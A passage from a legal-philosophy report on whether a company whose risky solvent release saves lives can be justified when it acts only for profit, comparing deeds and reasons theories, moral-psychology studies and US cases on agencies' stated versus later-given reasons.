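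Simester's distinction also depends on how we describe the wrong, and his rule gives no way of choosing between descriptions. In the English case *Re A (Children)*, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, whom it called Jodie and Mary. Both would die without the operation. If it went ahead, Mary would die within minutes but Jodie might live. As Edwards reads him, Simester considers the surgeons justified only if they operate to save Jodie. But a surgeon might know that the operation will save Jodie and perform it only to become famous. If the wrong is causing Mary's death, he merely foresees it, so his knowledge is enough to justify him. He intends to cut into Mary's body, however, so if that is the wrong, he is not justified, because fame is not a sufficient reason.

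The surgeon might answer that he will become famous only if Jodie survives, so he does act in order to save her. Edwards counts both an agent's ends and her means to those ends among her motivating reasons. On that definition, someone who cures people because they pay him acts for the cure as well as for the money. Many profitable activities are like this, including most of medicine. The solvent company in variant 3 is not, because nobody pays it to destroy parasites. So whether a business "acts only for profit" depends on whether it earns its profit by providing the benefit or would earn the same amount without it.

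### Weighing perceived risks against reasons

Another approach makes the agent's reasons part of the definition of recklessness. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009), in *Defeaters of Culpability*, a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, hold that culpability depends on the risks the agent believes she is imposing and her reasons for imposing them. She is justified if her reasons are sufficient to justify those risks. They would replace every other mental element in the criminal law, including intention and knowledge, with this comparison of risks and reasons. They think the law should intervene when the imbalance between the two is a gross deviation from the standard of a law-abiding citizen.

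Lawford-Smith, in a review of *Crime and Culpability*, describes the comparison as a pair of scales. The agent's beliefs determine what goes on each side, and the court decides which side is heavier. Suppose a woman bombs a factory because she believes it is empty and is the main supplier of weapons for an unjust war. In fact it makes car parts, and people are working overtime inside. Her mistakes do not count against her, but the court, not the bomber, decides whether stopping the supply of weapons would be worth the risk she thought she was taking.

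Alexander and colleagues, like Robinson, think that an observer who knew everything would see no risks, so they use the agent's own estimates of risk. Lawford-Smith replies that they have overlooked the probabilities that the evidence supports, which are objective but don't require perfect knowledge. We could use these probabilities and keep the rest of the theory. This change would make no difference for the company in variant 3, because its beliefs match the evidence.

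Whether that company's conduct is justified depends on which reasons count. The profit alone cannot outweigh ten deaths, but the rescues easily do if they count too. The theory's central formula suggests that they don't. As quoted by Simons in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, it requires the agent to compare the risks with the interests that she is "attempting to advance", and the company is not attempting to advance the interests of the 500. Lawford-Smith likewise takes the relevant reasons to be the agent's own reasons for imposing the risk.

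But the book also contains a sample jury instruction, under which an actor's reasons include the ones that motivate him and "any other reason that might justify his conduct of which he is aware". On this wording the 500 rescues count in variant 3, even though they did not motivate the company, but not in variants 1 and 2, where the company did not know about them. The chapter summary refers to the reasons the actor "had", which fits either reading. The jury instruction should decide the matter, because it is the only one of these passages that distinguishes motivating reasons from other known reasons. *A Reply to Our Critics* (2022) describes a later book by Alexander and Ferzan as a set of reflections on their views and not an attempt to rethink them.

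So a theory that seems to be about the agent's reasons gives the same result as the deeds theory for agents who know of a benefit and ignore it. The theories still differ in one way, because under the instruction jurors give each reason its "positive or negative force", which suggests that a bad motive could count against the agent. Profit is presumably a weak positive reason. A wish to see the ten people die would be a negative one, and jurors would have to decide how many rescues it offsets.

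### What the scales leave out

Simons argues that this comparison is less simple than it looks. Alexander and Ferzan ask jurors to sort reasons into those that are evil and greatly increase culpability, those that are merely antisocial or trivial, those that are decent but not good enough, and those that are weighty enough to justify the act. Simons thinks a full account of these categories might become as elaborate as the criminal codes it was meant to replace, and he complains that the sample instruction does not tell jurors which reasons belong where.

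He also denies that we can measure everything relevant on a single scale. In one of his examples, Kim and Larry both want to kill the same man. Larry fires at point-blank range and expects a 99% chance of success. Kim wants a challenge, so she fires from across the room and expects a 30% chance. Kim's act is much less risky on the scales, but Simons doubts that she is significantly less culpable. He thinks that intending a harm usually makes an agent more culpable than merely expecting it, so he sides with Simester and Sarch against Segev.

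The case of Kim and Larry does not quite establish that intention matters in itself, because both intend the death. It shows that a large difference in perceived risk may matter little when the agent's purpose is bad enough. To isolate intention, we would need two agents who expect the same harm and have the same final reason, like Alan and Bobby, and the difference between those two is hard to see.

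Simons thinks the formula also obscures the role of consent. Deborah drives carefully and gets little enjoyment from it, but her driving still creates a tiny danger for other people. Alexander and colleagues regard it as a close question whether so little enjoyment can justify even that danger. Simons answers that if other road users would not object to careful driving for slight reasons, Deborah's driving seems justifiable. Their agreement changes whether she needs a weightier reason, even though it doesn't increase her enjoyment.

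Simons applies the same idea to an agent with a terrible motive. Suppose a rich eccentric gives away thousands of plane tickets, hoping that some of the recipients will die in crashes. He has no reason to think the planes are less safe than others. He knows that the tickets benefit people, but that is not why he gives them away. Simons thinks that giving away the tickets might well be justifiable, because each recipient wants the trip and would accept the ordinary risk of flying.

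Although the eccentric hopes for deaths, the example supports the view that known benefits count even if they do not motivate the agent. If we say that he intended to endanger the passengers, he would not be justified under Simester's strict condition. Yet it would be strange to tell the recipients that nobody may hand them the tickets. The solvent case is less clear because the people who breathe the fumes may not be the people the parasite threatens. If they are different people, the company cannot rely on consent and must rely on the number of lives saved.

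Simons's criticism is a problem for deeds theorists too, because they have to say how much weight consent has and whether it matters if a risk is spread thinly over a million people or concentrated on ten. But the criticism gives them no reason to leave out the rescues, since it shows only that deciding how much a benefit justifies is harder than counting it.

### Purpose in the Model Penal Code

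A reasons theorist might read the Model Penal Code's reference to the "nature and purpose" of the conduct as requiring that the purpose justify the risk. The company's purpose in variant 3 is profit, so on this reading it would be reckless.

The Code's wording only requires the court to *consider* the purpose, along with other things, including the circumstances known to the actor, when deciding how far he fell short of a law-abiding person's standard. The company knows that the parasite is about to kill 500 people and that the solvent destroys it, and these are known circumstances whether or not the company cares about them. The Code therefore resembles the jury instruction in *Crime and Culpability*, which also mentions what motivated the actor and then adds what else he knew.

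On this reading, the word "purpose" still matters. Sometimes the benefit is only hoped for, as when a researcher tests a vaccine that may never work. The cure is not yet a circumstance that anyone could know, but it is the purpose of the test, and a court that ignored that purpose would find most medical research unjustifiable. The purpose may also make a risk harder to justify, as when a driver speeds to frighten his passenger rather than to reach a hospital.

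The Code also requires the risk to be "substantial". Each person's 1 in 100,000 chance of death may not look substantial, although ten expected deaths do. Alexander and Ferzan would drop this threshold, and Simons would at least let a very bad reason make up for a small risk. If a court took either approach, motive would decide some cases in which the danger was slight, but not variant 3, where the danger is already serious and the dispute is over what may be weighed against it.

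### Whether a bad motive adds to blame

Even if the release is justified, the company in variant 3 may seem more blameworthy than the one in variant 5, which would have saved the 500 without being paid. Segev finds it plausible that culpability depends ultimately on an agent's final reasons, the ends for which she acts rather than the means she adopts. He borrows a comparison between a mercy killer and a contract killer. Both believe they will cause a death and intend to. If one is much less culpable than the other, this can only be because one acts to end suffering and the other for money.

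This view treats the profitable cure differently than Edwards's definition of motivating reasons does. A manufacturer that cures patients because they pay for it acts for the cure as a means, but its final reason is the money. So it might meet Simester's condition for justification and yet, on the view Segev discusses, deserve no moral credit for the cure. These results are consistent because one concerns the act and the other the agent.

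Segev then asks whether the criminal law should follow final reasons more closely than it does. Some theorists argue that a legal system based mainly on beliefs and intentions is unjust, because culpability depends on final reasons and the law should track culpability. Segev finds that this argument works only if we assume, implausibly, either that the law must always match culpability exactly or that it ignores motives altogether. There may be good reasons for the law not to match culpability exactly, and some motives already count in defences and in sentencing. So even if the company in variant 3 is more culpable than the one in variant 5, we cannot infer that a court should convict it.

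Sarch (2017), in *Who Cares What You Think?*, reached a more definite conclusion about the law, arguing that nobody is criminally culpable merely for bad attitudes that do not show in their conduct. He doubted that we should punish a defendant for terrible attitudes even if the defendant credibly admitted to them. He therefore thought that the usual explanation for not punishing such attitudes, that they are hard to prove, was not enough.

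In *Too Objective for Culpability?*, Sarch (2023) uses numbers to explain how much of a bad attitude an act shows. Suppose the reasons for stealing a car should have a weight of 1 and the reasons against a weight of 10. A thief who hates the owner gives them weights of 20 and 2. If we blame her for every error in her reasoning, her culpability is (20 − 1) + (10 − 2) = 27. Sarch thinks this is too high for a car theft, however much she would have liked to do something worse. He counts only the smallest error that would lead an otherwise law-abiding person to commit the same theft. Raising the weight of the reasons in favour from 1 to 10.1 would be enough, so her culpability is 9.1.

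In variant 3, someone who knew what the company knew and gave every life its proper weight would have released the solvent to save the 500. The release therefore shows no error in weighing, because none is needed to explain it. The company was indifferent, but on Sarch's account its indifference adds nothing to its criminal culpability. The result is different in variant 1 because Sarch judges the act by the circumstances as the agent believed them to be. A company that thought it was trading ten lives for money must have overvalued the money or undervalued the lives.

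The legal theorist Alec Walen objects that this is a theory of how wrong an act is, since it largely disregards what the agent was thinking. Sarch replies that his account attributes culpability only if some ill will helped to cause the act, and never attributes more ill will than the agent had. This is a fair answer for acts that the law forbids, but Sarch's account covers only those acts. He says that the criminal law does not consider the ill will behind a legally permissible act. If a reasons theorist persuaded lawmakers that variant 3 was unjustified and should be unlawful, Sarch could not show that they were mistaken by arguing that the act manifested no ill will, because he reached that conclusion by assuming that the rescues count.

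Sarch's account is still useful against the common argument that, because the company did not care about the people it saved, it deserves punishment for the people it killed. Once we accept that the release was lawful, the remaining complaint is about the company's attitude, and Sarch gives a principled reason for not punishing that. Segev's analysis still lets us criticise the company for it.

### Mixed motives and the verdicts

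The company in variant 4 needed both the profit and the benefit before it would go ahead. The directors may have wanted the 500 rescues, but not enough to pay for them, so that both the rescues and the money motivated them. Or they may have wanted only the money but been unwilling to cause more deaths than they prevented. In that case, they checked that the benefit was large enough and went ahead for the profit, so the benefit removed an objection to the release but was not their reason for it.

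The directors who merely checked the figures resemble the woman who kills to avoid a push but would have accepted the push if nobody else had been in danger. They fail Simester's strict condition for justification but can meet Edwards's three-part condition. It is hard to see why they should have a weaker claim to justification than directors who were partly moved by the rescues, since they would have given up the profit if the figures had been unfavourable.

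Another company might have been willing to release the solvent for the benefit alone, like the company in variant 5, and also for the profit alone, like the company in variant 3. If both reasons moved it, it meets Simester's strict condition, even though it would have caused ten deaths for money alone. A reasons theorist who objects to variant 3 because of what the company was *willing* to do must also object to this company. One who objects only because the benefit did not move the company in variant 3 can call this company justified.

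These cases also raise a problem for the rule in some American jurisdictions that a defendant who pleads necessity must have acted mainly for the justifying reason. If the company would have stopped had either the profit or the benefit been missing, that does not show which was its main reason.

The table shows each theory's verdict on the five variants, where "Yes" means that the company is justified. In variant 3, the benefit did not motivate the company at all.

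| Theory | 1. Benefit unknowable | 2. Evidence unread | 3. Known but ignored | 4. Both needed | 5. Benefit enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeds theory, actual facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deeds theory, available evidence | No | Depends on whose evidence counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gardner's undefeated reason, if profit is permissible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gardner's undefeated reason, if profit is excluded | No | No | No | Yes, if the benefit moved it | Yes |
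| Simester's rule for intended wrongs | No | No | No | Yes, if the benefit moved it | Yes |
| Simester's rule for foreseen wrongs | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edwards's three-part condition, if profit is permissible | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perceived risks against all known reasons | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perceived risks against motivating reasons only | No | No | No | Yes, if the benefit moved it | Yes |

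Simester's rule for foreseen wrongs applies to the company because the solvent deaths are a side effect. The rule for intended wrongs is there for comparison.

Whether the company satisfies Gardner's condition in variant 3 depends on how we classify profit. If profit is merely a weak reason, the rescues make it undefeated, as they did in variant 1. If profit is an excluded reason, the company may not act on it, however many people the solvent saves.

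Profit seems to be a permissible reason for risky conduct, since people may sell ladders, cars and medicines for money although everyone knows that some buyers will die using them. Gardner's account of the criminal law might seem to exclude profit, because he thinks that a criminal prohibition excludes nearly every reason for doing what it prohibits. But his account works less well for recklessness than for intentional killing, where we can tell that the prohibition applies before we ask about justification. The law prohibits taking a risk only if the risk is unjustified, so we must know whether the conduct is justified before we can exclude profit on the ground that the conduct is prohibited.

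It is therefore more natural to treat profit as a weak reason than as an excluded one, and Gardner's original condition then justifies all five companies. This is too generous, since the company in variant 1 thought it was trading ten lives for money. Gardner's later requirement would avoid the result, because that company would have had no excuse if profit had turned out to be a defeated reason. On Edwards's view of indifferent agents, the company in variant 3 would have had no excuse either.

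### When the motive changes the deed

So far the release has been the same in every variant. In practice, a company that cares only about profit will often release a more dangerous product than one that cares about lives. A deeds theorist can then object to the release itself without mentioning the company's motive.

Suppose a seal on the solvent's containers would cut the expected deaths from 10 to 2 without changing the effect on the parasite. Fitting it would cost £4 million. If a court awards £2 million for each death, but only one victim's family in ten can trace the death to the solvent, the company can expect to pay £2 million in compensation without the seal and £400,000 with it. The seal would save the company £1.6 million in compensation, which is £2.4 million less than it costs, so a company that wants to maximise its profit will leave it off.

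The deeds test counts all the deaths, including those that nobody traces. Simons describes the formula for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The seal costs £4 million and prevents eight expected deaths, which amount to £16 million of harm even if we value a life at only the £2 million that the court awards. Simons adds that we can weigh precautions this way without aiming simply to maximise welfare, so a deeds theorist who gives extra weight to people's rights can also use the formula.

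As with the masks, the company cannot defend the omission by pointing to the 500 rescues, which would have happened anyway. The money is the only benefit it can weigh against eight deaths.

The omission is also unjustified under the reasons theories. Simester's lenient rule does not help the company, because there is no sufficient reason for the omission that it could be aware of. Alexander and Ferzan's scales do not help either, because none of the benefits the company knows about depends on leaving off the seal. The company does not meet even Gardner's original condition, since profit is no longer part of a set of reasons that includes 500 rescues, and by itself it does not outweigh the deaths. The omission also shows insufficient regard in Sarch's sense, because nobody who weighed eight lives properly would have left off the seal.

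A change in the law could reverse the company's decision without improving its character. If every family could trace its loss to the solvent, the seal would save the company £16 million in compensation, so the company would fit it out of greed. It would then expect to cause two deaths and save 500 people, at a reasonable cost and with the safest method available. A deeds theorist would have no objection left, and a reasons theorist who still thought the release unjustified could appeal only to the company's indifference.

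## How people judge good results from bad motives

Deeds theorists and reasons theorists both claim that ordinary people share their view. In *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*, Robinson and Darley (1998) tested these claims experimentally and concluded that lay intuitions are consistent with the deeds theory and inconsistent with the reasons theory. They then considered what this implies for how criminal codes should define and grade offences, formulate defences and word acquittals.

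The strength of their conclusion depends on which reasons theory people's intuitions contradict. *Testing Competing Theories*, a later book chapter on the research, contrasts the objective merits of the deed with the actor's belief, "mistaken or not", that she was justified. On this "belief theory", an agent is justified if she thinks she is. Fletcher and Edwards hold a stricter theory, which requires both that facts favour the act and that the agent acts for those reasons. The table shows how the theories differ, assuming that the company in variant 3 of the solvent case believes the 500 rescues justify the release.

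| Theory | Jill, who unknowingly prevents a murder | The officers who mistook Waldorf for a fugitive | The company in variant 3, which knows of the benefit and ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeds theory, actual facts | Justified | Not justified | Justified |
| Belief theory | Not justified | Justified | Justified |
| Edwards's three-part condition | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |

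People who deny that the officers were justified reject the belief theory, but they may still agree with Edwards. The belief theory and the deeds theory also imply the same judgment about variant 3, so evidence against the belief theory does not show what people think of a company that knows about a benefit but does not care about it.

The deeds theory differs from both of its rivals on Jill's case, but the difference is hard to test. Deeds theorists who would convict her of attempt, as Westen would, expect people to punish her less than a murderer. Reasons theorists who think punishment should partly reflect results expect the same. A lighter sentence for Jill is therefore weak evidence for the deeds theory unless people also say it was permissible to shoot Earl.

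*Justice, Liability, and Blame*, an earlier book by Robinson and Darley, reported eighteen studies of lay intuitions and treated the use of force and the creation of risk as separate questions. On Ferzan's reading, even Robinson applies different standards to risk and to mistaken self-defence. The public may do the same, so we should not assume that people who accept the deeds theory for self-defence also accept it for dangerous products.

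### Wrongness, blame and character

Cushman (2008) pointed out that psychologists studying moral judgement had been asking different questions. Some asked how much blame or punishment an agent deserved. Others, following Jean Piaget's research on children, asked whether the agent had behaved badly, wrongly or naughtily. Two people may seem to have acted equally wrongly but to deserve different punishments because their actions had different results.

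*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews Cushman's experiments and the research that followed. Cushman's participants judged an act wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted to cause harm and believed she would, whether or not harm occurred. Their judgements of blame and punishment depended much more on the outcome. Cushman explains this with two mental processes. One responds to intentions and beliefs and produces judgements of wrongness. The other responds to who caused a bad outcome and combines with the first to produce judgements of blame and punishment.

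If people judge Jill in the same way, they will say that she acted wrongly, because she wanted to kill a man and knew of no good reason to do so. But they may punish her less than if her shot had saved nobody. A study's result could therefore depend on the question asked. A researcher who asked only about wrongness would report that the public accepts a reasons theory, while one who asked only about punishment might report that it accepts the deeds theory. This is an extrapolation from Cushman, who mainly compares harms that occur with harms that do not, rather than benefits the agent knows about with benefits she doesn't.

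Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments in which people blamed and punished the same reckless act more harshly when it caused severe harm. Kneer and Machery report that people infer from a terrible outcome that the agent was more careless, and that they punish more severely even after the researchers allow for that inference. So the public will probably think worse of the ten unlucky solvent companies than of the 90 lucky ones, although all 100 acted on the same evidence.

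For intentional acts, blame depends heavily on why the agent acted. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, describe a "step model" of how people arrive at blame. An observer notices that something bad has happened, then decides whether an agent caused it and whether she did so intentionally. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons and blames her less the better they justify the act. A schoolboy who hurts another boy to defend his sister gets less blame than one who wants to start a fight. If the harm was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented it and could have.

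This model describes blame, and deeds theorists already accept that motives affect blame. A reasons theorist may welcome the model because it refers to the agent's own reasons, but it would support a reasons theory of justification only if people also thought that the boy who wanted a fight acted impermissibly *because* he wanted one, even though hitting the bully was the only way to protect his sister.

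The model also raises the question of whether people treat deaths like those from the solvent, which the company foresaw but did not aim at, as intentional. The Psychologist reports that the philosopher Joshua Knobe investigated a similar question in 2003 by giving passers-by in a Manhattan park a story about a company's chief executive. Kupfer and colleagues summarise Knobe's side-effect studies as finding that people called side effects intentional when they harmed the environment, but not when they helped it.

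If people judged the solvent the same way, they would say that the company intentionally killed ten people but did not intentionally save 500, although it expected both results and aimed at neither. This resembles Gardner's rule that unintended harms count against an act while unintended benefits do not count in its favour. It could complicate Simester's view, which seems to require a sufficient motivating reason only for intended wrongs, because jurors who think that foreseen deaths are intentional might apply his strict condition to a company that he would judge by the lenient one.

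People can judge a person's character differently from the person's act. In one study that Kupfer and colleagues describe, participants thought badly of a person who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they judged the killing morally right. In another, people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, though they considered neither request wrong. These results support the deeds theorist's claim that we can approve of an act and disapprove of the person who does it. The killing case is an imperfect test, though, because the agent also wanted to save the others. A better test would use an agent who did not care whether anyone was saved.

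People sometimes let their view of a person affect their judgment of what that person did. In an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, participants judged a speeding driver who had caused an accident. They attributed worse mental states to him, such as recklessness, when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, although the driving and the accident were the same. A jury might likewise infer from a company's greed that the company understood the danger better, or took less care, than it actually did. The jury would then count the motive twice, as a fault in itself and as evidence of a state of mind for which there may be no other evidence.

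### Good done for private gain

The agents in these studies mostly cause harm, but *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) examines people who do good for selfish reasons and harm nobody. It begins with the case of Daniel Pallotta, whose for-profit company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. When the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, the criticism was so fierce that his company soon collapsed. Pallotta reported that donations from one annual fund-raiser then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

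In Newman and Cain's first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who spent several hours a week helping at a woman's workplace in order to win her affection. For some participants the workplace was a homeless shelter, and for others it was a coffee shop. Both stories said that his intentions were selfish but that he did a good job. Participants who read only the shelter story rated him as less moral than those who read only the coffee shop story. A third group read both stories and rated him about equally moral in each.

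In the second experiment, 93 adults chose between two fund-raising promoters. One charged a flat $10,000. The other, Daniel, charged 5% of what he raised, so he earned more by raising more. Participants who imagined running a charity were willing to give up $173,470 on average to avoid hiring Daniel. Those who imagined running a corporation that wanted money from investors would give up only $59,090. The corporation group also rated Daniel as more moral than the charity group did, although his fees were the same.

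In the third experiment, 145 adults judged a business owner who wanted more customers and either gave millions to charity or spent millions on advertising. Some participants also read a reminder that he could have spent the money the other way. Participants who didn't read the reminder thought slightly worse of the donor than of the advertiser. Those who did read it thought much better of the donor.

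| Comparison | Rating when the selfish act helped a charity | Rating when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, each participant reading one story | 4.75 | 5.62 |
| Fund-raising promoter | 5.53 | 6.24 |
| Business owner, no reminder | 5.70 | 6.34 |
| Business owner, with reminder | 6.53 | 5.49 |

Newman and Cain argue that the pattern depends on what observers compare a person with. When someone does good for selfish reasons, observers imagine him doing the same good unselfishly, and he looks worse by comparison. They do not make this comparison for someone who is merely selfish, because it does not occur to them that he could have helped a charity unless they are reminded.

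The evidence for the basic effect is modest. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least as large as that in the volunteer experiment would still occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. The figure is 2.9% for the promoter's rating and 5.2% for the business owner without a reminder, just above the usual 5% limit. Newman and Cain excluded 21 people from the second experiment, most for failing a comprehension check and the rest for inconsistent choices. The evidence for the reminder's effect is much stronger, since a pattern that strong would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. Kupfer and colleagues cite the experiments for the narrower claim that people find actions more praiseworthy when the motive is altruism rather than self-interest.

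A reasons theorist should be cautious about using these findings. Gardner's rule would give the volunteer no credit for helping homeless people, but the participants judged him more harshly for it. None of the theories of justification implies that an act becomes worse when it also does some good. The penalty disappeared when participants could compare the two cases, so it looks more like an oversight than a principle about motives.

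The ratings do not bear directly on the dispute. In the volunteer experiment, Newman and Cain averaged answers about how ethical and moral the man was with answers about whether participants approved of his actions. A participant who thought he was a shallow person doing useful work might give the same average as one who thought he should have stayed at home. The experiment also involved no danger to weigh against the good he did.

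The corporate group's answers suggest that people do not object to profit itself but are more suspicious of it when the work is supposed to be charitable. In a fourth experiment, Newman and Cain asked 206 adults about a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight HIV/AIDS and malaria. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*, participants rated Gap poorly if they were reminded that it kept the other half, but more highly if they also considered that it could have given nothing. Newman concluded that the effect "can be framed away". A company that sells a solvent as a solvent might therefore face less hostility than one with identical motives that advertises the same product as a gift to people threatened by a parasite.

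### What the experiments can settle

Surveys are most useful for predicting whether a legal rule will work as lawmakers intend. Malle and Nelson (2003) argue that if the law defines a concept slightly differently from how jurors already use it, the everyday meaning will interfere, jurors will decide unreliably, and the public will think less of the justice system. "Justified" may plausibly be such a concept. If lawmakers adopted a pure deeds theory and jurors kept asking what the defendant was trying to do, different juries could reach different verdicts on the same facts.

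The existing evidence covers risky business conduct poorly. Robinson and Darley (2007), in *Intuitions of Justice*, described judgements about serious wrongdoing as nuanced and widely shared. But *Intuitions of Justice & the Utility of Desert* (2013) limits the agreement to a "core" of wrongdoing, chiefly violence and taking things without consent. Selling a useful product that will kill a few unidentified people does not clearly belong to that core. In *Testing Lay Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson says he and Darley never meant their earlier book to be definitive and hoped to start a long-term project that many other researchers would join.

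A survey about the solvent should also avoid asking only whether the company was "justified", because someone who says yes may mean that the release was permissible, that the company had a good reason for it, or only that nobody should punish the directors. Malle and colleagues found a similar problem with the word "responsibility", which researchers have used for causing something, foreseeing it, intending it and acting wrongly. A better survey would describe the companies in variants 3 and 5 and ask separately whether each may release the solvent, how much blame it deserves and how far people would trust it. A deeds theorist expects the answers about permission to match, even if the answers about blame and trust do not. If many people knew that 500 people would die without the release and still said that only the company in variant 5 may release the solvent, that would be evidence that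 they accept a reasons theory.

A match with most people's judgements would not show that the theory is true, because people can be wrong about both risk and morality. The source of those judgements also matters. Cushman and Young (2011) note that intuitions about permissibility often match philosophical principles and legal doctrines, but they connect these patterns with how people ordinarily attribute causes and intentions. If we call harmful side effects intentional and helpful ones unintentional because of how we attribute intentions generally, a principle that fits this habit, like Gardner's, gains little support from the fit.

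Theorists cannot dismiss the surveys altogether, however, because both sides rely on intuitions about cases. Steinhoff's man with the umbrella, Thomson's bomber pilot and Edwards's woman who kills for a promotion persuade only readers who share the author's judgement of the case. If most people disagreed with one of these judgements after thinking about it, theorists who relied on it would have to explain why their own intuition was more reliable.

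The theorist might say that, unlike other people, he has compared the case with other cases. Newman and Cain's first experiment gives this answer some support, since participants who read both stories did not rate the volunteer as less moral for helping at a shelter. But the same standard applies to the theorist. His intuition about a greedy company carries more weight if he has also considered an equally greedy company that saves nobody and a generous one that causes the same deaths.

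## Finding out why an agent acted, and treating reasons given afterwards

We know the motives of the five solvent companies because they are part of the example. In real disputes, we often depend on what the agent tells us after someone has complained about the danger, when claiming a good motive would help the agent. Before deciding whether to believe the agent, we need to understand what the agent is claiming.

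### Three ways of citing a benefit

Suppose all five companies answer their critics by saying that the solvent saved 500 people. This is true in every variant, but the companies are not all making the same defence. In variant 5, the company is reporting a reason it had when it released the solvent. In variant 3, it is citing a benefit it knew about, but which was not a reason for its decision. In variant 1, it is citing a benefit that scientists discovered later. The company in variant 2 also learned of the benefit later, although the evidence was already published.

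The companies might instead have said that they released the solvent *in order to* save 500 people. That is true in variant 5 and false in variants 1, 2 and 3. In variant 4 it is at best half true, because the company also needed the profit. A critic who proves the statement false shows that the company misdescribed its motives, but not that the rescues didn't happen or don't count.

The deeds and reasons theories all let an agent rely on a reason it held at the time if the benefit is real and large enough to outweigh the danger. A benefit that the agent knew about but did not act for also counts under any deeds theory, under Simester's rule for foreseen wrongs, and when we weigh perceived risks against all known reasons. Under Edwards's condition, it counts only if the agent relied on it in judging that it could act. A benefit discovered later counts under a deeds theory based on the actual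 facts, but under one based on the available evidence, it counts only if the evidence already existed. All three kinds of benefit can count under Gardner's original condition if profit is a permissible reason.

So a company's motives matter on only some of these theories, but on most of them it matters *when* the company learned of the benefit.

### Holding agencies to their original grounds

Some rules in American public law restrict a decision-maker to its original reasons, and others let it rely on new ones. The leading cases concern public power, not private risk-taking, so we should look at why judges adopted each rule before applying it to a company.

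Between 1937 and 1940, the managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission, which regulates American securities markets, refused to let these shares convert into stock of the new company as other preferred shares would. The managers would get back only what they had paid, plus 4% interest. The Commission accepted that they had bought honestly and at a fair price, but it based its refusal on principles that it said courts had already established.

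In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the principles the Commission had relied on did not forbid the purchases. The Commission also argued that its experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court agreed that Congress had given the Commission broad powers to prevent abuses, but the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order, so the order could not stand.

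The Court reasoned that Congress had entrusted this judgement of policy to the Commission, so a court that upheld the order on a policy ground the Commission had not adopted would be making the judgement itself. Courts also cannot review a decision properly unless they know the considerations behind it. By contrast, an appeal court will usually affirm a lower court's correct decision even if the reason given was wrong, because the appeal court could have supplied the right reason itself.

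Justice Black dissented, complaining that the majority was sending the case back only so that the Commission could use more words. The Commission then recast its reasoning and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947. So under *Chenery*, an agency's bad reason for an act doesn't make the act permanently wrong. The rule requires the body with authority to make the relevant judgement, which is close to Thorburn's view of justification.

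The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2012 the Department had created DACA, a programme that let certain people brought to the United States as children apply for temporary protection from removal and permission to work. About 700,000 people had used it. In 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the programme because the Attorney General had concluded it was unlawful. Nine months later, after courts had found fault with this explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended the decision on additional grounds, including the importance of showing that the government would enforce immigration law.

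The Court refused to consider the new grounds. An agency may explain its original reason more fully, or make a new decision for new reasons, but it may not use new reasons to defend the old decision. The Court thought this rule gave people a chance to respond in time, spared them from having to answer changing reasons in court, and gave them confidence that the agency's reasons were not just convenient for the litigation. Eidelson, who had co-written a brief for some of the challengers, defends the refusal in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (2020).

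Justice Kavanaugh disagreed and, according to the Federalist Society's summary, thought Nielsen's memorandum reasonably explained the decision. In his view, the rule against later reasons restricted an agency's lawyers, not the agency itself. The majority replied that the problem was the timing of the reasons, regardless of who gave them.

The Court also faulted Duke's original reasoning because she had not considered withdrawing work permits and other benefits while still protecting people from removal. The government argued that the Department could reasonably see the two as linked. The Court answered that even a valid reason not to separate them would not show that the Department had considered doing so. In this report's terms, a normative reason may have existed without being anyone's motivating reason.

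*Chenery* and *Regents* still differ from a reasons theory because they concern the grounds an agency *stated*. An official who states an adequate ground but secretly acts on a different one can satisfy the rule unless someone exposes her.

### Genuine purposes and conceivable ones

The Supreme Court came closer to asking about actual motives in *United States v. Virginia* (1996). The Virginia Military Institute, a state college, admitted only men. Virginia argued that this added to the diversity of its colleges. Because governments had long excluded women on grounds that sounded benign, the Court put the burden of justification on the state. It required the justification to be "genuine, not hypothesized or invented *post hoc* in response to litigation".

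The Court compared Virginia's claim with what the state had done. When Virginia founded the college in 1839, it offered women no higher education, so it was not trying to give both sexes a range of options. By the mid-1970s all four of its public women's colleges had become coeducational. In 1990 an official commission said that colleges should treat students without regard to sex. When the college reviewed its own policy in the 1980s, the reviewers concentrated on how hard it would be to attract women. The Court concluded that diversity was not the real purpose.

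Nobody in the case disputed that single-sex education benefits some students. The Court refused to count this benefit in the policy's favour partly because Virginia had not maintained the policy in order to provide it. This reasoning resembles a reasons theorist's, although the Court was applying a special standard for sex discrimination.

For ordinary economic legislation, the rule is nearly the opposite. Congress had exempted some cable television systems from local licensing if they served only buildings under common ownership or management. Companies that linked separately owned buildings to a shared satellite dish complained that the distinction was irrational. Even the Federal Communications Commission, which administered the law, could offer only a justification that a judge had suggested.

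In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld the law and suggested justifications of its own. A common owner could bargain with the cable operator on behalf of all the tenants, so they would need regulation less. Where buildings had different owners, the first operator to install a dish could connect the neighbouring buildings cheaply and undercut its competitors. The Court said it was "constitutionally irrelevant" whether these reasons had motivated Congress.

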